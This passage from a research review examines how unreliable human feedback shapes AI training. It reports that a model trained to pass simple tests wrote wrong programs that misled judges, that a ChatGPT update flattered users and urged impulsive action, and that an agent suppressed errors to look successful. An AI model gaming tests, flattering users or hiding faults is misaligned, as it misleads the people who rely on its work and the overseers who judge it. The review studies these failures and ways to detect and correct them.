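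The programming experiment is sounder. Its main flaw is a reward that checks only two simple tests, but the researchers chose this deliberately, described it clearly and based it on observations of how people check programs. Most of the problem descriptions were complete. When the researchers rewarded programs for passing every test, false positives rose much less. The same length limits probably applied to that run, and if so, they can't explain why the two rewards produced different results. The finding that the trained model's programs are harder to read is less certain, because a length limit could encourage dense code whatever the reward.

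The programming result is therefore reasonable evidence that a model trained to pass the kind of test people write will produce wrong programs that get past those people. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the study used ten judges, one small model, a set of competition problems and a simulated rater whose habits matched those of the judges. Nobody has repeated the human study with longer limits on the model's inputs and outputs. The result also doesn't show what a much more capable model would do, since a model that can solve most of the problems has less to gain from programs that only pass the easy tests.

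### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Training on approval went wrong more clearly in a commercial product, though with a different kind of feedback. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

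The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings had probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

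Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Most of OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had also helped to train the model, so it was a poor way to check the result.

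These ratings differ from the preference labels of paid raters. Users rate answers in their own conversations, often about their own plans or feelings, without guidelines on what to reward. Paid raters usually compare answers to someone else's request and have less personal reason to enjoy being agreed with. Chandna and colleagues, who make the same distinction, accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products, but do not think this establishes how often training on paid raters' labels does so. The kinds of fault also differed. Users could recognise flattery within days of the release, whereas a fault in a program that passes its judge's tests may not show until someone gives the program an input nobody thought to try.

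## Training models on labels known to be unreliable

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested ways to use training data from people or models that often cannot tell right answers from wrong ones on the task. Models that imitated faulty examples still learned something useful. Further training on preference comparisons added little or nothing, but the same kind of comparisons helped when the researchers used them to correct the examples.

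### Imitation and preference training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People write demonstrations, which are answers to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. The model also learns to imitate mistakes in the demonstrations.

For the preference step, Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an implied reward from the policy itself:

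$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability before preference training began. The more training has raised an answer's probability, the higher its implied reward. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it fits the raters' choices. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. (In the formula from Shapira and colleagues, a larger β had the opposite effect.)

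### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The researchers needed tasks with known answers and a supervisor that often got them wrong. They chose school mathematics problems (GSM8K), SQL database queries (BIRD), and general instructions mixed with unsafe requests that the model should refuse (SaferPaca). In most experiments the supervisor was a small language model. It learned from correct answers to half of the training questions, then wrote demonstrations for the other half. A second copy learned to choose the better of two answers. A larger model then trained on the small models' output.

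In one mathematics setting, a model with 2 billion parameters wrote the demonstrations used to train one with 7 billion. The paper's charts suggest that only about a third of the demonstrations reached the right answer. Even so, the larger model outperformed the smaller one in this setting and the three others, a result researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. A likely explanation is that the larger model already knew a good deal of mathematics and needed the demonstrations mainly to learn what kind of answer to give. It still copied many of the errors, and it did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

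DPO therefore had many errors to correct, but it brought little or no improvement in any of the four settings. The table shows accuracy in the mathematics setting after each round of training. Iterative label refinement is the researchers' alternative to DPO. cDPO and rDPO are versions of DPO designed for noisy labels.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
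| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The two noise-resistant versions assume that every label has the same chance of being flipped. Ye and colleagues suspect that these versions failed because the small model's errors were systematic. When a perfect judge made the comparisons instead of the small model, DPO did improve the larger model, even one that had started from faulty demonstrations.

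### Why DPO could not correct the errors

Ye and colleagues blame over-optimisation, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. With perfect comparisons, DPO worked best with a small β, which lets the policy change a lot. With unreliable comparisons, a small β made the policy worse, and only a narrow range of larger values helped. But a large β stopped the policy from moving far enough to unlearn the errors it had copied.

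A calculation shows the conflict. If raters choose the right answer over a wrong one with probability $q$, a policy that fits their choices perfectly multiplies the odds of giving the right answer by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose fine-tuning on bad demonstrations has left a model ten times as likely to give a certain wrong answer as the right one.

| | Raters choose the right answer 75% of the time | Raters choose the right answer 48% of the time |
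|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | Wrong answer still 7 times as likely | Wrong answer 10.3 times as likely |
| β = 0.1 | Right answer 5,900 times as likely | Wrong answer 22 times as likely |

With β at 3, bad labels do almost no harm, but good labels barely help. At 0.1, good labels fix the error, but bad labels more than double the model's odds of making it. Developers have to choose one β for the whole dataset, usually without knowing which questions their raters get wrong.

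### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Iterative label refinement leaves the policy alone and changes the demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not see.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration where the rater prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset, starting with the most confident choices.
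5. Train a new model from scratch on the updated demonstrations.

In an experiment with people, one prompt asked for an explanation of "random forest". A worker had written that it was a natural forest that does not appear on maps. The model correctly described a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, and another participant chose its answer as the replacement. Splitting the data mattered because this model had learned to answer such questions from the other half, without seeing the worker's mistake, while a model trained on that mistake might have repeated it. With DPO, the participant would have compared two answers from the trained model, and if both had been about woodland, neither choice would have taught it the right meaning.

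Training from scratch also lets the model change a great deal without over-optimising. After one round, the model had moved much further from the original than it had with DPO.

Ye and colleagues say that the demonstrations improve as long as raters choose the better answer more than half the time. The exact threshold depends on the mix of new answers. Suppose 120 of them would replace a wrong demonstration with a right one, and 80 would do the reverse. A rater who chooses correctly 60% of the time accepts 72 of the improvements and 32 of the mistakes, for a net gain of 40 correct demonstrations. A rater who chooses correctly 48% of the time would still add about 16.

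This calculation is too optimistic, though. Performance got worse on every task when the researchers replaced demonstrations without asking for any comparisons, so even unreliable comparisons were useful. The researchers suggest that the decline may have come from training a model on its own unchecked output.

The gains were modest, however. In the mathematics setting, refinement finished less than four percentage points ahead of DPO, and most of the model's answers were still wrong. Refinement also depends on the model producing a better answer than the one in the dataset. If its new program has the same hidden bug as the old one, comparing the two does not help.

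### How closely the simulation resembles paid raters

A small model's mistakes come from failures of reasoning, so they are more realistic than randomly flipped labels, but they may not be the mistakes people make. The small judge learned to tell correct answers from the output of partly trained models, which had not been trained to get high ratings from it. Paid raters may compare a correct program with a wrong one that looks better because earlier training rewarded appearance. OpenAI's contractors could also run the code, which the small judge could not do.

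The measure of correctness for database queries is also imperfect, because it only checked whether a query returned the right result from a test database. A query that should exclude cancelled orders but doesn't would pass if that database had none. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether either method reduces silent defects.

For a more realistic test, the researchers recruited online workers to write demonstrations for 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each. In the comparisons, workers had 30 seconds to a minute per pair and could not look anything up. That was even less than the few minutes some of Google's contract raters described. As judged by GPT-4o, a 70-billion-parameter model improved more over two rounds with refinement than with DPO.

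These results support repairing demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence about unreliable comparisons. They looked most like the simulations with bad demonstrations and good comparisons, and Ye and colleagues conclude that people could still compare these answers fairly easily under time pressure. Comparing two long programs in a minute would have been a much harder test. Workers also chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, perhaps because the model had stopped improving on the human demonstrations or because its answers had become harder to judge.

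The researchers tested only DPO and its variants, so the results may not apply to RLHF with a separate reward model. They suggest the two approaches could be combined, with refinement before preference training.

### Raters who contradict themselves

The reliability of real preference data is hard to measure because most datasets have no answer key and raters seldom judge the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where raters contradicted themselves in two datasets that make such cases detectable, PRISM and PluriHarms. Raters score AI answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms, both on a scale of about 100 points.

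The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the texts were in meaning, then collected similar pairs that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly the standard deviation of such differences.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
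| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

The median PRISM rater's consistency was much lower than the overall figure. This can happen if a few consistent raters contributed many of the pairs. A rater with only one or two pairs can also easily reach 50% or 100%.

Some contradictions were extreme. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases with identical text as "non-attitudes", meaning the rater probably had no real opinion.

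These figures don't measure factual error. A greeting has no correct score, and someone who gives the same answer 60 one day and 85 the next might still prefer it to a worse answer both times. The PluriHarms figure also comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap of 15 points could be the right judgement. For the three equivalent pairs, scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The paper's figures are also not quite consistent. One table implies about 255 gaps of 16 to 30 points in the four unequal pairs alone, but the paper reports only 240 gaps of at least 15 points across all seven.

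Consistent raters are not necessarily more accurate. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The scale may explain part of this link, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. In code review, a rater who approves every program with a hidden bug would be perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks with clear differences in quality probably capture stable preferences, and that nobody knows whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

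### The estimate that 39% of labels are noisy

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger estimate. In HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers, a program called Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of 321,600 labels (39%) as suspect.

Cleanlab looks for possible labeling errors by using a classifier trained on part of the data to predict the labels of the rest. It flags an item if the classifier gives a different label a high enough probability. Nobody checked whether the flagged answers were better or worse than the raters had said.

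Much of the 39% may come from how the researchers prepared the data. They treated each answer as a separate item, labelling "chosen" answers good and "rejected" answers bad. But raters had only said which of two answers was better. If one pair contains answers worth 8 and 7 out of 10, and another contains answers worth 4 and 3, a rater who judges both pairs correctly rejects the 7 and chooses the 4. A classifier that rates answers one at a time would predict the opposite labels for those two answers, and Cleanlab could flag both as mislabelled.

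The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of labels in SHP, which also records preferences between answers, but only 1.4% to 6.1% in three datasets that score each answer separately. The comparison suggests that 39% is a poor estimate of how often raters chose the worse answer. It doesn't prove that the conversion caused the high figures, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

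Cleanlab can also miss errors. If raters regularly approve programs with a certain hidden bug, the classifier learns to predict approval for them, and Cleanlab doesn't flag the wrong labels. The true share of factual mistakes could be lower or higher than 39%.

### Modelling when a rater is likely to be wrong

If some labels are less reliable than others, training can take this into account. One common assumption is that raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulates errors this way, with average error rates of 20% and 40%. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* describes the chance of a correct label as

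$$\sigma(\text{rater's ability} \times \text{difference in quality})$$

A rater with an ability of 1 labels a pair correctly 88% of the time when the difference is 2, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. The formula keeps the chance of a correct label at or above 50%, however hard the pair, so it does not cover cases where a buggy program wins most comparisons because it looks better. Changing a single character, such as `<` to `<=`, can also make a large difference to a program's correctness.

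Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate the chance of a wrong label separately for each pair. If $p$ is the probability that a rater truly prefers the answer marked as chosen, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that something flipped the label, the probability of seeing that label is

$$(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$$

The method predicts $\varepsilon$ from features of the pair, such as the length of the answers and how predictable they are to the model. It then uses $\varepsilon$ to adjust the weight of each label in DPO training. For a pair where the policy has no preference yet ($p$ = 0.5), a label that is certainly right ($\varepsilon$ = 0) gets a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.3 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and to zero when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.8, the weight is −0.3, so training favours the answer that the rater rejected.

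With 40% of labels flipped in one dataset, a small model trained with ordinary DPO picked the answer favoured by the original labels 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. The new method raised this to 70.8%. The written answers improved less. An AI judge preferred the new method's answers to the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 64.4% for DPO's answers.

However, Xu and colleagues created the errors with a formula based on the same kinds of features that their method can use. The formula also flipped every label above a fixed threshold, which makes the pattern easier to learn. They measured success against the original labels, so any mistakes already in those labels counted as correct. These original labels came from an AI model, so this part of the study did not involve human rater error.

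Their theory also assumes that noise usually "stems from external factors rather than inherent errors in human decisions". This covers a tired rater who clicks the wrong button, but not one who reads a program carefully, misses the bug and records what they believe.

Labels alone usually can't show how often raters are wrong on a particular kind of item. Suppose raters choose one kind of answer 70% of the time. Three explanations fit equally well:

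| True preference for that answer | Chance of a flipped label | Share of labels in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 70% |
| 90% | 25% | 70% |
| 10% | 75% | 70% |

In the last case, the worse answer usually wins. Xu and colleagues deal with this by first training the part of their method that predicts $\varepsilon$, using what the policy has learned early on, and then updating that part and the policy in turn. The theory is that models learn general patterns before they memorise errors. Without this first step, accuracy in one test fell from at least 96.8% to between 77% and 85%. Their proof that the method finds the right error rates assumes that the policy already predicts true preferences accurately, which is not true of a policy that has learned to favour answers with hidden bugs.

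Other methods estimate how reliable each rater is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models that can give a rater a negative score and reverse their labels. This works when one rater systematically disagrees with the others, but not when all of them miss the same bug, because their labels then agree. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for what each annotator knows, and reports that the resulting preference models give more weight to factual accuracy. To apply this to code, developers would need to know which bugs each rater can recognise.

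### Leaving out suspect labels

A simpler repair is to ignore labels that look wrong. In their DPO experiments, Ye and colleagues trained only on the 15% of comparisons in which the small judge was most confident. After one round, accuracy was 36%, compared with 32% when they used every comparison. The filtering helped DPO avoid damage, but further rounds still brought no improvement.

Pan and colleagues developed SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the reward model's predictions for answers similar in meaning and discards the labels that fit worst. The share it discards is fixed at Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate, so on HH-RLHF it would discard 39% of the data.

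To test SelectiveRM, researchers flipped 20% of the labels in three datasets and trained reward models on the altered data. SelectiveRM reduced the average squared error in predicting the original labels from 0.083 to 0.063 in one dataset, 0.120 to 0.107 in another and 0.089 to 0.057 in the third. Policies trained with SelectiveRM reward models also gave somewhat safer answers. On one test of harmful requests, the share of safe responses rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

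The method assumes that correct labels match the labels of similar items more often than wrong labels do. Label flips that don't depend on an answer's content fit this assumption well. In a different setting, where people compare the movements of simulated agents, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that errors that depended on an item's features were substantially harder to filter out than uniform errors.

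When bugs are hidden, the filter could remove correct labels. Suppose ten raters each review a slightly different program with the `/safedir` bug. Nine approve their programs, and one tries a directory with a similar name, finds the bug and rejects the program. The rejection is the only correct label, but it differs from the labels on nine similar programs, so the filter would probably discard it.

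### Adding a few labels that are known to be right

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, accept that noisy labels alone are generally not enough and add a small set of correct ones. The method uses them to estimate two error rates for each kind of item: $\mu$, the chance that a rater rejects a good answer, and $\nu$, the chance that a rater approves a bad one. If raters approve a share $a$ of the answers, the share that is really good is

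$$\frac{a-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

Suppose experts check a sample of file-handling programs and find that ordinary raters approve 95% of the correct ones and 80% of the faulty ones. If raters approve 86% of a new batch, the estimated share of correct programs is only 40%, which is 0.86 minus 0.80, divided by the 0.15 gap between the two approval rates in the sample. This correction can undo a strong systematic bias, but it is sensitive to small errors. If raters had approved 89% of the batch, the estimate would be 60%.

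In tests on the same three datasets, the researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped others at rates that varied from item to item. They then measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained. On the hardest dataset, ordinary training did worse than always predicting the average, while SelectiveRM explained 29% of the variation and CleanRM 34%. When CleanRM had to use a single error rate for all items instead of estimating separate rates, it explained only 10%.

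The correction fails if no rater can see a certain bug, because raters then approve faulty and correct programs equally often, say 95% of the time. With $\mu$ at 0.05 and $\nu$ at 0.95, the denominator is zero, and the approval rate is 95% whether all the programs work or none do. Giving these labels more or less weight can't help, because they contain no information about the bug. Lang and colleagues found the same problem when an installation looked identical whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes taking raters' beliefs into account, but this helps only if their labels change when the hidden fact changes.

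The missing information has to come from a source that can detect the bug, such as an expert with enough time or a more complete set of tests. Inserting known bugs, as OpenAI did, is an easy way to get correct labels. It could show how often raters miss those kinds of bug, but not kinds that nobody has thought to insert.
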